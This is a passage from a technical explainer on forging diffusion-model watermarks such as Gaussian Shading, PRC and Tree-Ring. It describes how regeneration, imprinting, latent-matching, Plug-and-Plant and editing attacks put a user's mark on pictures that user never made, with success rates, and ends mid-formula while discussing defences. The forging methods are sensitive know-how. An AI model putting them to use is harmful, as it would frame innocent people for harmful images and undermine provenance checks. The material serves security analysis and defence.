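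Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with SDXL, a larger model that makes pictures with four times as many pixels. The operator and the forger both used SDXL, and the forger had 50 source pictures per seed. Without a defence, the verifier accepted nearly every forgery. SDXL's initial noise has 65,536 values instead of 16,384, which may make the marks more redundant and so more tolerant of errors.

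### Why the secret key doesn't help

The forged picture contains Bob's string in encrypted form, and the operator decrypts it with its own key. The forger would have to break the cipher to read the string or change it to somebody else's, but doesn't want to do either.

The forgery works even if every picture gets a fresh nonce, because the forger copies the signs of one picture's noise, and the keystream that decrypts that picture also decrypts the copy. With Gaussian Shading, the operator has to try all of its stored nonces on any picture it checks, including the nonce of the lighthouse picture. PRC and Gaussian Shading++ put what the verifier needs into the noise itself, so the forger copies that too.

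An operator might try to prevent forgery with a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute for a given message. In *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication*, Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026) tested marks that include such a tag. The message contained a compressed copy of the prompt, the random seed and some decoding data, and the tag was 64 bits long. The forger had the operator's model and knew everything about the method except the key. The researchers made 100 forgeries for each combination of three marks and two prompt collections. They counted a forgery as carrying the mark only if the verifier recovered every bit of the message correctly and the tag was valid.

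The forgeries passed this strict test almost every time:

| Mark | Source pictures from short captions | Source pictures from user prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PRC | 97% | 96% |
| Gaussian Shading | 98% | 89% |
| T2SMark | 99% | 99% |

T2SMark is a newer watermark embedded in the initial noise. Gaussian Shading's 89% is probably due to the longer prompts in the second collection, which lengthen the message and leave room for fewer copies of each bit. The message still survived forgery more often than it survived blurring, which left it intact in only 74% of genuine pictures from the same collection.

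The tag was valid because the message hadn't changed since it was written for the lighthouse picture. A valid tag proves that someone with the key wrote the message, but not that the message belongs to the picture it arrived in. Qiu and colleagues therefore don't treat a valid tag as proof of authenticity. Their verifier uses the recovered message to rebuild the original picture and compares it with the one being checked.

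A digital signature has the same weakness if it covers only an account number. The signed version of Gaussian Shading++ might reject some forgeries, but only because it is too fragile to survive ordinary blurring.

The key limits whom a forger can frame. Qiu and colleagues calculate that if the verification service allows at most $2^{24}$ attempts per key, about 17 million, a forger's chance of getting an altered message accepted is at most $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. So the forger can't take Bob's picture and rewrite the message to name someone else. To frame a particular person this way, the forger needs a picture that carries that person's mark, so the limit does little to protect anyone who posts their pictures publicly.

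Making the watermark undetectable doesn't prevent the forgery either, because a forger who copies the whole noise array doesn't need to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge running only limited forgery tests. They write that combining their techniques with earlier ideas on unforgeable attribution would immediately give a version provably resistant to forgery, but the version they built and tested doesn't include this. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that such a version would have to authenticate the picture's content as well as the message in its noise.

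Because the mark is undetectable, a forger without the key or access to the verifier can't check whether Bob's picture has one or whether the forged picture has kept it. But if the operator is known to mark every picture, the forger can safely assume that Bob's is marked, and in Wang and colleagues' test, more than nine out of ten forged pictures kept the mark.

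## What keeping the model secret does and does not prevent

In the forgeries described so far, the forger had a copy of the operator's own model. An operator might hope to prevent these forgeries by keeping its model secret, which was the earliest advice. After describing how an attacker could frame Bob, Yang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that "protecting the model from leakage is crucial for operators".

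The advice follows from how inversion works. Every inversion step uses the network's noise estimate, so the forger can retrace Bob's picture most accurately with the network that made it. A different network gives slightly different estimates at each step, and the errors build up. A different encoder adds an error before the first step, because it turns the picture into a different latent. The mismatch introduces error again when the operator uses the right model to invert the harmful picture, which the forger generated with the wrong one.

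Yang and colleagues tested a worst case in which the attacker has the operator's model. They expected real attackers to be weaker but didn't measure how much weaker. To stand in for the operator's private model, they used three versions of Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download.

Hiding the generation settings instead of the model would achieve little. Yang and colleagues varied the number of generation steps and the number of inversion steps separately, from 10 to 100, and recovered at least 99.9% of the mark's bits in every combination. This helps both verifiers and forgers who don't know which settings the operator used.

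### Forging with a different model

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* put the advice to the test. The forger in this study knows nothing about the operator's model and uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a proxy, both to invert Bob's picture and to generate the harmful one. The operator uses one of four other models:

- **SD2.1-Anime** is a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that the researchers trained further on 10,000 captioned anime pictures.
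- **SDXL** is a larger model from the Stable Diffusion family.
- **PixArt-Σ** estimates noise with a transformer, a different kind of network from the one in Stable Diffusion 2.1.
- **FLUX.1** also uses a transformer, and its latent has 16 layers instead of 4.

For each model, Müller and colleagues generated 1,000 marked pictures and used a harmful prompt to make one forgery from each. The operator then inverted the forgeries with its own model. For Gaussian Shading, the operator compared the recovered string with the strings of 100,000 users and required more than 181 of the 256 bits (about 71%) to match. Every picture had a fresh key and nonce. For Tree-Ring, which can't identify users, the researchers set the test to misread 1% of unmarked pictures as marked.

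| Operator's model | Gaussian Shading: traced to the target user | Gaussian Shading: average share of bits matching | Tree-Ring: detected as marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD2.1-Anime | 98.3% | 92% | 89.6% |
| SDXL | 99.5% | 91% | 96.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 93.4% | 88% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 65.6% | 74% | 12.8% |

Keeping SDXL secret would therefore have done almost nothing for Bob. The forger didn't have it and still framed him 99.5% of the time.

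FLUX.1's watermark was harder to forge but still not safe, because a single accepted forgery is enough to accuse Bob. The forgeries matched on 74% of the bits on average, just above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so about a third of them fell below it. An operator that had to try the nonces of a billion stored pictures would have to require 191 matching bits. Roughly half the forgeries would then fail, if the matches follow a bell curve.

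Tree-Ring resisted forgery much better than Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1, partly because its signal is weak there. The operator writes the rings into one layer of the noise, which makes up a quarter of the noise in the other models but only a sixteenth in FLUX.1. The verifier still detected the mark in forgeries about 13 times as often as it would falsely detect it in unmarked pictures.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the newer marks in 2026. Their operator used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and their forger used the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The verifier accepted between 69.2% and 86.6% of the forgeries, fewer than when the forger had the operator's own model:

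| Mark and source pictures | Forger has the operator's model | Forger has Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PRC, captions | 95.6% | 75.1% |
| PRC, user prompts | 92.2% | 69.2% |
| Gaussian Shading++, captions | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Gaussian Shading++, user prompts | 94.7% | 78.1% |

Forgers' success rate was between 10 and 23 percentage points lower without the exact model, but most of their forgeries still succeeded.

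### Why one model can stand in for another

To find out which models a forger could use in place of the operator's, Müller and colleagues tested every pairing of seven models, making 100 forgeries for each of the 49 combinations. Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Waifu Diffusion, an extensive community fine-tune of an earlier Stable Diffusion version, were almost interchangeable. When one was used to forge Gaussian Shading marks made with another, nearly all the bits matched. Forgeries also transferred well to and from Common Canvas and Mitsua Diffusion One, which have the same general design as Stable Diffusion but were trained from scratch on different pictures.

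The researchers suspected that the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) affected how well forgeries transfer between models. They ran 100 photographs through each model's encoder and compared the resulting latents. Forgeries tended to transfer better between models whose encoders produced similar latents. Common Canvas and Stable Diffusion 2.1 have the same autoencoder, with weights that agree to within a thousandth, and SDXL's autoencoder closely resembles PixArt-Σ's.

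Similar autoencoders can't fully explain why forgeries work across models. Mitsua's encoder produces quite different latents from Common Canvas's, yet forgeries transferred easily between the two models. In the main test, forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 2.1 also succeeded slightly more often against SDXL, which has a different autoencoder, than against an anime fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 2.1, although the source pictures came from different prompts.

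Another likely reason is that these networks all learn the same task. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* that the ideal noise estimate depends on the training pictures and the noise levels, not on the network's design. Two well-trained networks should therefore make similar estimates, even if their makers never shared code or weights.

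### The error a different model leaves behind

Similar estimates are still not identical, and Lee and colleagues set out to prove that the difference limits the forger. Given Bob's picture, the operator's model implies a probability distribution over the latents that could lie behind it, and the forger's proxy implies a slightly different one. Let $D_{\text{irr}}$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, which is zero only if they are the same. Let $R$ be the amount of information about the latent that the forger can extract, in bits per number, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of both distributions. The theorem gives a lower limit on the forger's mean squared error, which simplifies to

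$$D_{\min}(R)\;\ge\;D_{\text{irr}}+\frac{D_{\text{irr}}+\sigma^2}{4^{R}}$$

Each extra bit of information shrinks the second term by a factor of four but leaves the first unchanged. On this account, a forger can't get below $D_{\text{irr}}$ by inverting more carefully or using more computing power. Only a better proxy would lower that limit, which is zero for a forger who has the operator's own model.

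The formula is more a model of the problem than an exact limit. It assumes that both distributions are bell curves with the same variance and different centres. Lee and colleagues checked this and found it roughly true, with variances for SDXL and PixArt-Σ that were 1.23 and 0.95 times that of Stable Diffusion 2.1. A more serious problem is that the proof adds $D_{\text{irr}}$ to the squared error without deriving that step, although a divergence between distributions and a squared error are different kinds of quantity. The general idea is still sound, because a forger who aims at the wrong centre will miss by at least the distance between the centres, however precise the aim.

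The measurements are more useful than the theorem. Lee and colleagues compared the noise that the operator originally drew with the noise recovered after a forger's proxy had been at work. With Gaussian Shading on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the squared error was 0.217 for genuine pictures, 0.534 when the forger had the same model and 1.262 when the forger used Stable Diffusion 3. (They estimate $D_{\text{irr}}$ by subtracting the first figure from each of the others. This gives 0.317 even for identical models, where the true value is zero, so the estimate must also include errors from the extra round of inversion and generation.)

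The signs of the noise values hold the mark, so an error of 1.262 is less damaging to a forgery than it sounds. The noise has a variance of 1, so a forger who ignored Bob's picture and guessed zero for every value would have a lower squared error, 1, but would reproduce none of the signs.

### When the error stops a forgery

To see what these errors do to a mark, one can convert them into wrong signs. Suppose that the recovered numbers have the same spread as the original ones and a correlation of $\rho$ with them. The mean squared error is then $D=2(1-\rho)$, and the share of signs that disagree is

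$$q=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\rho=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(1-\frac{D}{2}\right)$$

For $D=1.262$, this gives 38% of the signs wrong. A vote among 64 copies then gets about 98% of Gaussian Shading's bits right, or about 250 of 256, if the errors are independent. Clustered errors would lower that number, but 250 is far above 181. Lee and colleagues found that the verifier detected the mark in 99.1% of these forgeries, even though the forger couldn't remove the error.

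The PRC mark tolerates fewer wrong signs, up to about 36% to 39% according to Wang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues tried to forge it with several combinations of models, and the table shows their results alongside the calculated share of wrong signs. The squared errors come from pictures with Gaussian Shading marks, but they should be similar for PRC, because both marks leave the noise looking ordinary.

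| Operator's model | Forger's model | Squared error | Wrong signs (calculated) | PRC mark detected in forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.534 | 24% | 97.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.004 | 33% | 95.2% |
| SDXL | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.239 | 38% | 0.3% |
| PixArt-Σ | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.252 | 38% | 2.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.262 | 38% | 11.7% |
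| FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.333 | 39% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.512 | 42% | 0.0% |
| FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.552 | 43% | 0.0% |

(Lee and colleagues give the second result as 95.2% in their table and 52.7% in their text. Either figure is far above those for mismatched models.)

Forgeries made with the operator's own model stay below PRC's limit, while those made with an unrelated model reach or exceed it. Keeping the model secret can therefore prevent most forgeries of this mark. But the margin is thin, and the protection fails if the forger has a close relative of the operator's model. Using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to forge marks from the closely related Stable Diffusion 2.1, Wang and colleagues got 69% to 75% of their PRC forgeries accepted.

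Lee and colleagues instead argue that PRC resists a forger with a proxy because the mark is undetectable, which keeps the forger from estimating the marked noise accurately. This seems unlikely, because inversion works the same way whether or not the forger can detect a mark. A forger who has the operator's model can't detect PRC either, yet succeeds more than nine times in ten. Gaussian Shading with fresh nonces is also undetectable, but it doesn't resist forgery with a mismatched model. The number of wrong signs each mark tolerates fits the results better.

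An operator might therefore want to raise Gaussian Shading's threshold to make it less tolerant. Müller and colleagues tested this idea by comparing forgeries with genuine pictures after everyday damage, including JPEG compression, visual noise, a slight rotation and a 10% crop. Some damaged originals matched on no more bits than the forgeries did, so any threshold that rejected the forgeries would also reject those originals. PRC's lower tolerance similarly causes its verifier to miss more genuine pictures after blurring than the Gaussian Shading++ verifier does.

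### How a reused nonce exposes the pattern

A secret model is no help if the operator writes the same pattern into many pictures. If an operator using Gaussian Shading keeps one key and one nonce for all of Bob's pictures, they all start from the same signs. Write $s_i$ for the sign at position $i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and $|g_{ij}|$ for the random size of the number at that position in picture $j$. The average over $n$ pictures approaches

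$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_i\,|g_{ij}|\;\longrightarrow\;s_i\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.8\,s_i$$

The random sizes average out and the signs remain. Inversion errors blur the result, but those that differ from picture to picture also average out. A forger who collects enough of Bob's pictures can therefore learn a pattern that isn't clear in any single one. If the operator draws a fresh nonce each time, $s_i$ changes at random between pictures, so the average approaches zero and the forger learns nothing.

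Sharing one key and nonce among all users also breaks the encryption. Let $r_i$ and $r'_i$ be the bits of two users' repeated strings and $K_i$ the shared keystream. Combining the encrypted bits from the two users' pictures gives

$$(r_i\oplus K_i)\oplus(r'_i\oplus K_i)=r_i\oplus r'_i$$

The keystream cancels. What remains is 64 copies of the same 256 bits, a repetition that anyone can spot without the key.

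Forgers can also average the pictures themselves instead of the recovered noise. This takes many pictures but no diffusion model, so keeping the model secret doesn't prevent it. A team that published this attack in 2024 reported that it could forge Gaussian Shading watermarks. When Müller and colleagues repeated it with a fresh key and nonce for every picture, the forgeries matched only half the bits, no better than guessing, even with 5,000 pictures. They concluded that the earlier team had reused the key and nonce. They partly blamed the original Gaussian Shading paper, which didn't make clear that every picture needs fresh ones, although its published code does draw a new nonce each time.

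Tree-Ring has no nonce to change, since every picture carries the same rings. When the averaging attack used 5,000 pictures, the detector found the Tree-Ring mark in all forgeries on SD2.1-Anime and SDXL, 93% on PixArt-Σ and 90% on FLUX.1. Forging with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy had worked only 12.8% of the time on FLUX.1, so keeping that model secret protected the mark against most proxy forgeries but not against averaging.

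### What to guard, and what each loss costs

Keeping **the watermark key** secret matters most. A forger who had the key could decrypt Bob's string and write it into fresh noise, as the operator does, instead of only copying his mark. If the forger also had the model, the forged image would have no copying errors for a defence to find. The forger could also write a different user's mark or check each forgery before posting it. Every trace that relied on the key would then be open to doubt.

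The key is also hard to keep secret, because the marks described here use the same key for reading and writing. If an operator gives an outside service the key so that it can check pictures, the service can also forge marks. Keeping the key in-house avoids this, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a third party then needs the operator's help to verify a mark. Outsiders can check the signed version of Gaussian Shading++ themselves, but Yang and colleagues warn that it "remains vulnerable to forgery when attackers use proxy models with similar parameters".

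**Keeping the model's weights secret** matters less than the 2024 advice suggests, but how much less depends on the watermark. For an operator that uses Gaussian Shading on a model like SDXL, a leak would change little, because forgers already succeed with a public model. A leak would do much more harm to an operator that uses PRC on a model with no closely related public model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the forgery rate in that case was near zero without the weights and above 90% with them.

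A leak of the weights would also be hard to repair. Issuing a new key wouldn't help, because the forger doesn't need to read the mark. Training a new model would protect only new pictures, since the leaked model still matches every picture that users made with it. The protection can also weaken without a leak if someone else publishes a similar model. Wang and colleagues' own defence assumes that the forger may have the model, and relies instead on a secret key and a secret network that summarises what a picture shows.

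**A fine-tune of an open model** should count as public, even though an operator might think that its own training has made the model unique. Müller and colleagues built SD2.1-Anime to test this. As they trained it for longer, forgeries made with the original model matched on fewer bits, but the decline levelled off after about 4,000 training steps, with the average still above the threshold. Against the finished model, 98.3% of forgeries succeeded. A lighter method of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, gave similar results.

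The autoencoder is worth guarding if it is private, but often it isn't. Common Canvas and Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, use identical autoencoders. If an operator trains its own noise-estimating network around a public autoencoder, forgers already have part of the model. Training a private autoencoder might help, but the evidence is only a correlation. FLUX.1 has a lower forgery rate than Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the two models differ in their autoencoders, networks and latent sizes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributed.

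The operator has to avoid reusing nonces but doesn't have to keep them secret. Fresh nonces are harder to manage than to generate, and the original Gaussian Shading requires a long list of them, which makes reuse tempting. PRC and Gaussian Shading++ remove this temptation because they need no list.

**Access to the verifier** lets a forger test several forgeries and use one that passes. When Müller and colleagues counted a success if at least one of several attempts on the same source picture passed, the success rate on FLUX.1 rose from 65.6% to 88% for Gaussian Shading and from 12.8% to 35% for Tree-Ring. Wang and colleagues assume that the forger has no such access, which is realistic for a verifier open only to known platforms and fact-checkers, but not for a public website where anyone can upload a picture. An operator that offers public checks can at least limit and record queries, and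 it can return a yes or no instead of the number of matching bits, which would let a forger see how close each attempt came.

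## Other ways a user's mark can end up on a picture they did not make

Regeneration forgery always produces a new picture, so the forger must accept whatever the model draws from Bob's noise. Other methods put Bob's mark on a picture that already exists, such as a press photograph, or change what Bob's own picture shows. These methods leave different clues, which an investigator who looks only for signs of regeneration may miss.

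### Imprinting a mark on an existing picture

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* also introduced imprinting forgery. The forger slightly alters an existing picture until the verifier finds a user's mark in it. In the paper's example, a photograph of the moon landing gets the mark of a user who had asked for a picture of a diving cat. The user gets the blame for the picture, and a real photograph appears to be AI-generated.

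The forger starts with one of Bob's pictures, the photograph to be altered and a proxy model. As in regeneration, the forger first inverts Bob's picture to get the noise estimate $\tilde z_T$. The forger then looks for a change $\delta$ to the photograph's latent that makes the photograph invert to nearly the same noise:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\lVert \mathrm{Inv}(\mathcal{E}(x_P)+\delta)-\tilde z_T\big\rVert$$

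Here $x_P$ is the photograph and the double bars stand for the distance between two arrays. The encoder and the inversion are the proxy's.

Müller and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of marked pictures and ordinary photographs, with the same proxy, operator models and thresholds as in their regeneration test:

| Operator's model | Gaussian Shading traced to the target user, imprinting | Same, regeneration | Tree-Ring detected, imprinting |
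|---|---|---|---|
| SD2.1-Anime | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93.4% | 84% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 65.6% | 23% |

Imprinting did much better than regeneration against Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1, probably because it keeps correcting the photograph until the noise matches, while regeneration has only one pass.

On FLUX.1, the share of forgeries traced to the target user rose from 26% early in the search to 95% at the end, but the photographs got steadily worse. By the end, their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel error in which higher is better, was about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range. Müller and colleagues attribute much of this error to edges that shift slightly, which changes many pixels without making the image look as bad as one would expect from the ratio. On LPIPS, a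 measure designed to follow human perception in which 0 means identical, the difference from the original rose from 0.12 to 0.25.

Faces and lettering show the most damage, because the autoencoder distorts them even before the forger changes anything. But the forger can leave those areas out of the search and put the original pixels back afterwards, so an undistorted face doesn't rule out imprinting. An older copy of the photograph without the mark is a better clue, because it means the operator's generator probably didn't make the picture.

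### Two cheaper variants

Imprinting is slow because the forger must run the full inversion at every step of the search. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* by matching latents instead of noise. They alter the photograph's pixels until an encoder maps it to a latent close to that of Bob's picture. The verifier's inversion then takes both latents to similar noise. The forger needs an encoder but no network for estimating noise.

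The idea relies on many pictures inverting to the same noise, which gives each mark a region of latents that the verifier will accept. To show that such regions exist, Jain and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures with one mark and 1,000 without it, and it separated them perfectly. This is weak evidence on its own, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 2,000 points in a space with 16,384 dimensions. Stronger evidence is that moving an unmarked latent across the boundary made the verifier accept it.

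In tests on 200 pairs of pictures, the Gaussian Shading forgeries succeeded 97% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 100% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.0, under a test with a false-positive rate of one in a million. Tree-Ring forgeries succeeded 79% to 94% of the time, but under a much looser test that would accept one unmarked picture in 20. The pixel errors were smaller than in Müller and colleagues' forgeries.

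The forger always used the encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was the operator's own encoder in one case and came from the same model family in the other. So the results don't show that the method would work against a model like FLUX.1, whose autoencoder is quite different.

Jain and colleagues also tried to remove marks the same way, but succeeded on only 11% to 70% of pictures marked with Gaussian Shading. They suggest that a mark carrying more information needs a stronger signal, which is harder to erase and easier to copy.

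Their method may also leave a clue in the forged photograph. If the photograph's latent is close to the latent of Bob's lighthouse, decoding the photograph's latent again should bring back some trace of the lighthouse. This is a prediction from the method, not a measured result.

*Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Plug-and-Plant, a method that does not need the search. It relies on diffusion models that redraw an existing photograph, most of them used to sharpen or enlarge pictures. Such a model follows the photograph closely but starts from noise, and the forger supplies Bob's noise. The method took 4 to 29 seconds per picture, compared with about 20 minutes for imprinting on the same machine, so one person could forge many pictures in a day.

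Zhu and colleagues tested several of these models on three sets of photographs, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy for recovering Bob's noise. When the operator used SDXL, 99% to 100% of the forgeries were traced to the target user. The share ranged from 24% to 91% on PixArt-Σ and from 31% to 98% on FLUX.1, depending on the redrawing model and the photographs.

The operator in this test had only 1,000 users and tolerated one false match per thousand unmarked pictures. A larger operator would reject more of the forgeries because it has to require more matching bits. An operator with a million users requires about 72% of the bits to match, and the forgeries on PixArt-Σ matched on 61% to 75% on average.

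The redrawing models that preserved the mark best also produced the worst-looking pictures. The others often scored higher on image quality than imprinting did, so an investigator can't count on visible damage. But a model that redraws a photograph makes up some of its fine detail, so a comparison with an older copy may show differences in hair, foliage or small lettering.

### Editing Bob's own picture

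Someone can also download Bob's lighthouse picture and add a weapon or change the words on a sign. This requires no knowledge of watermarks. The trace is partly right, because Bob did generate the original, but he didn't add the part that made it harmful.

Arabi, Witter and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, call this the "Cat Attack". They pasted a cat, scaled to between 30% and 60% of the picture's dimensions, onto marked pictures and measured how well different watermark tests detected the edit. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Gaussian Shading, Tree-Ring and a third initial-noise mark, WIND, all scored 0.000. Scores that far below guessing presumably mean the tests consistently accepted the edited pictures as genuine.

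The vote among copies explains why Gaussian Shading doesn't notice. A cat 60% as wide and 60% as tall as the picture covers at most 36% of it. Suppose that it scrambles every sign underneath, so that half of those are wrong, and that 10% are wrong elsewhere. The total share of wrong signs is

$$0.36\times0.5+0.64\times0.1\approx 24\%$$

and the vote can correct nearly all of the resulting errors.

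AI editing tools change a picture more thoroughly, because they usually redraw all of it from a text instruction. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight marks against five such editors. They started from 100 captions and edited each marked picture in five ways: swapping an object, swapping the background, changing the style, changing a colour or attribute, and changing a pose or shape. These are the results at the editors' main settings, with each test set to misread about 1% of unmarked pictures as marked:

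| Mark | Detected after editing | Detected after editing and further damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |

The ranges cover the five editors, and the further damage includes JPEG compression and blur. With a stricter threshold of about one in a million, the verifier still detected Gaussian Shading in 99% to 100% of edited pictures. Lee and Cho measured detection, not tracing among many users, but such a strong match suggests that tracing would usually still identify Bob. One of the five editors made fairly small changes, so its results are a weaker test.

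Repeated editing doesn't reliably remove the mark either. After five edits with one of the tools, the detection rate for Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, but the verifier still found Gaussian Shading in nearly every picture. Several people can therefore edit a picture until most of what Bob asked for is gone, and it can still carry his mark.

That editor, InfEdit, starts from fresh random noise, so reuse of Bob's noise can't explain why the mark survives. In their comparison of published marks, Lee and Cho suggest that the signal is in features the editor preserves, such as textures or the arrangement of objects. They call this a hypothesis and haven't identified the features.

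Many other marks are more fragile. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) reports that after edits with FLUX.1 Kontext, a text-guided editor, three other watermarks were detectable in only 16% to 24% of bedroom pictures and 61% to 75% of everyday scenes. A different editor left the same marks detectable at least 95% of the time. In *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026), even light edits significantly damaged several marks embedded in finished pixels.

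A pasted object leaves a clue, because the recovered noise should match Bob's everywhere except under the object. When Arabi and colleagues added a test for such patches to their own mark, the score for detecting the cat rose from 0.551 to 0.982. The clue is less reliable with AI editors. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) found that a Stable Diffusion tool for filling in part of a picture also changed pixels outside the chosen area, because it passed the whole picture through its encoder and decoder. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) reports that the generation process itself can spread a local edit further.

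Even a clear patch shows only where someone changed the picture. *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (2026) points out that nobody can recover the original content from the edited picture alone. The investigator needs Bob's original, the operator's copy or some record made when the picture was generated.

### Copying a mark from finished pixels

A pixel-level mark lies on top of the finished picture, so anyone who can estimate its pattern can add it to another picture. *MetaSeal* (2025) describes two other methods: extracting the mark and embedding it again, and adjusting a picture until the detector's neural network accepts it.

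Estimating a mark usually took many pictures that carried it. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, needed only one. They trained a network to score clean photographs higher than photographs with artificial patterns added, without showing it any real watermarks. They then altered a marked picture to raise its score and used what this removed as an estimate of the mark.

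The team copied marks from 100 pictures onto 100 others. The forgeries got 100% of the bits right for a mark called CIN, 83% for MBRS and Video Seal, and 61% for TrustMark, compared with 50% for guessing. The team didn't measure how often a forgery would have matched a particular user. But MBRS carried 256 bits in this test, and 83% of those is about 212, well above the 184 correct bits that Gaussian Shading requires with a million users.

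The results differ depending on how closely each mark is tied to its picture. CIN and MBRS add nearly the same pattern to every picture, so averaging 100 pictures worked at least as well as the new method. Video Seal adapts its pattern to the picture, so averaging fails, but its reader's output mostly doesn't depend on the picture, so it accepts a pattern made for a different one. TrustMark probably resists forgery because both its pattern and its reader depend on the picture. Souček and colleagues recommend training readers to reject marks that come from another picture.

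This method can't forge marks in the initial noise, because those marks shape the scene itself and aren't a separate layer that can be copied. Copying a pixel-level mark changes the picture less than imprinting does, with a typical error under 3% of the brightness range compared with about 10%. The method sometimes mistakes natural texture, such as the surface of water, for part of the mark. It would then copy that texture along with the mark, and faint traces of Bob's picture might show up in the forgery.

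An operator that marks both the noise and the pixels can check a picture for both marks. A forger who regenerates a picture with a proxy model copies Bob's noise mark but not his pixel mark, which would have to be forged separately. A missing pixel mark is only weak evidence of forgery, though, because AI editing and other heavy processing can also destroy it.

Leaving aside chance matches and faulty detectors, these are the main ways in which Bob's mark can reach a picture he didn't make:

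| Route | Starting material | New or existing content | Typical clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | One of Bob's pictures and a proxy model | New | Extra errors in the recovered noise |
| Imprinting | One of Bob's pictures, another picture and a proxy model | Existing | Shifted edges, distorted faces or text, an older unmarked copy |
| Matching latents (Jain and colleagues) | One of Bob's pictures, another picture and an encoder | Existing | An older unmarked copy, perhaps traces of Bob's picture after decoding |
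| Plug-and-Plant | One of Bob's pictures, another picture, a proxy model and a redrawing model | Existing, redrawn | Fine details that differ from an older copy |
| Local editing | One of Bob's pictures and an editing tool | Bob's picture, partly changed | Noise that fails to match in one area, Bob's original |
| Copying a pixel-level mark | One picture with the mark and another picture | Existing | Texture from Bob's picture, no matching mark in the noise if the operator uses both |

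## Looking for signs of forgery in the recovered noise

An operator can't change the watermarks in pictures that users have already posted, but it can change how the verifier checks them. Several defences therefore keep the watermark unchanged and search the recovered noise for errors that a forger would have added.

### Asking for a closer match

The simplest defence is a stricter threshold. An operator with a million users could require, say, 230 matching bits instead of 184.

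But Müller and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to stop forgeries would also reject some genuine pictures after everyday damage. In their tests on SD2.1-Anime and PixArt-Σ, genuine pictures with black and white speckles on 5% of the pixels matched only about as closely as the forgeries, for both Gaussian Shading and Tree-Ring. Some forgeries also matched as closely as undamaged genuine pictures.

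Imprinting forgeries are even harder to exclude this way. Duong, Lei and Lau (2026) found in *PGID* that such forgeries matched more than 99.9% of Gaussian Shading's bits after 150 rounds of adjustment. Genuine pictures match about 97% after ordinary damage, so a threshold high enough to reject these forgeries would also reject many genuine pictures that had been damaged.

The number of matching bits is also a coarse measure, because the vote among copies hides most of the wrong signs. The noise array contains more information than the 256 bits the verifier extracts from it.

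### Drift and deformation

Lee and colleagues compare the whole recovered array $\hat z_T$ with the noise $z_T$ that the operator originally drew. Their global measure is the cosine similarity:

$$S(z_T,\hat z_T)=\frac{\sum_i z_i\,\hat z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \hat z_i^2}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two arrays, treated as arrows in a space with 16,384 dimensions. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Random arrows in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so Lee and colleagues expect a forger's errors to show up as a change of direction, which they call drift.

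If the recovered numbers have the same spread as the originals, $S=1-D/2$, where $D$ is the mean squared error. The errors that Lee and colleagues measured for Gaussian Shading on Stable Diffusion 2.1 then correspond to angles of about 27 degrees for genuine pictures, 43 degrees for forgeries made with the same model, and 68 degrees for forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 3.

Their local measure looks for deformation in small parts of the array. They divide it into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and compute a covariance matrix for each patch, which records how much the values in each layer vary and how far they vary together. Let $t_1,\dots,t_M$ be the positions in a patch, each a list with one value per layer, and let $\bar t$ be their average. The matrix is

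$$P=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}(t_j-\bar t)(t_j-\bar t)^{\top}+\varepsilon I$$

where the small term $\varepsilon I$ ensures that $P$ has an inverse. If $\hat P$ is the matrix for the same patch of the recovered noise, the distance between them is

$$d(P,\hat P)=\sqrt{\sum_i \ln^2\lambda_i}$$

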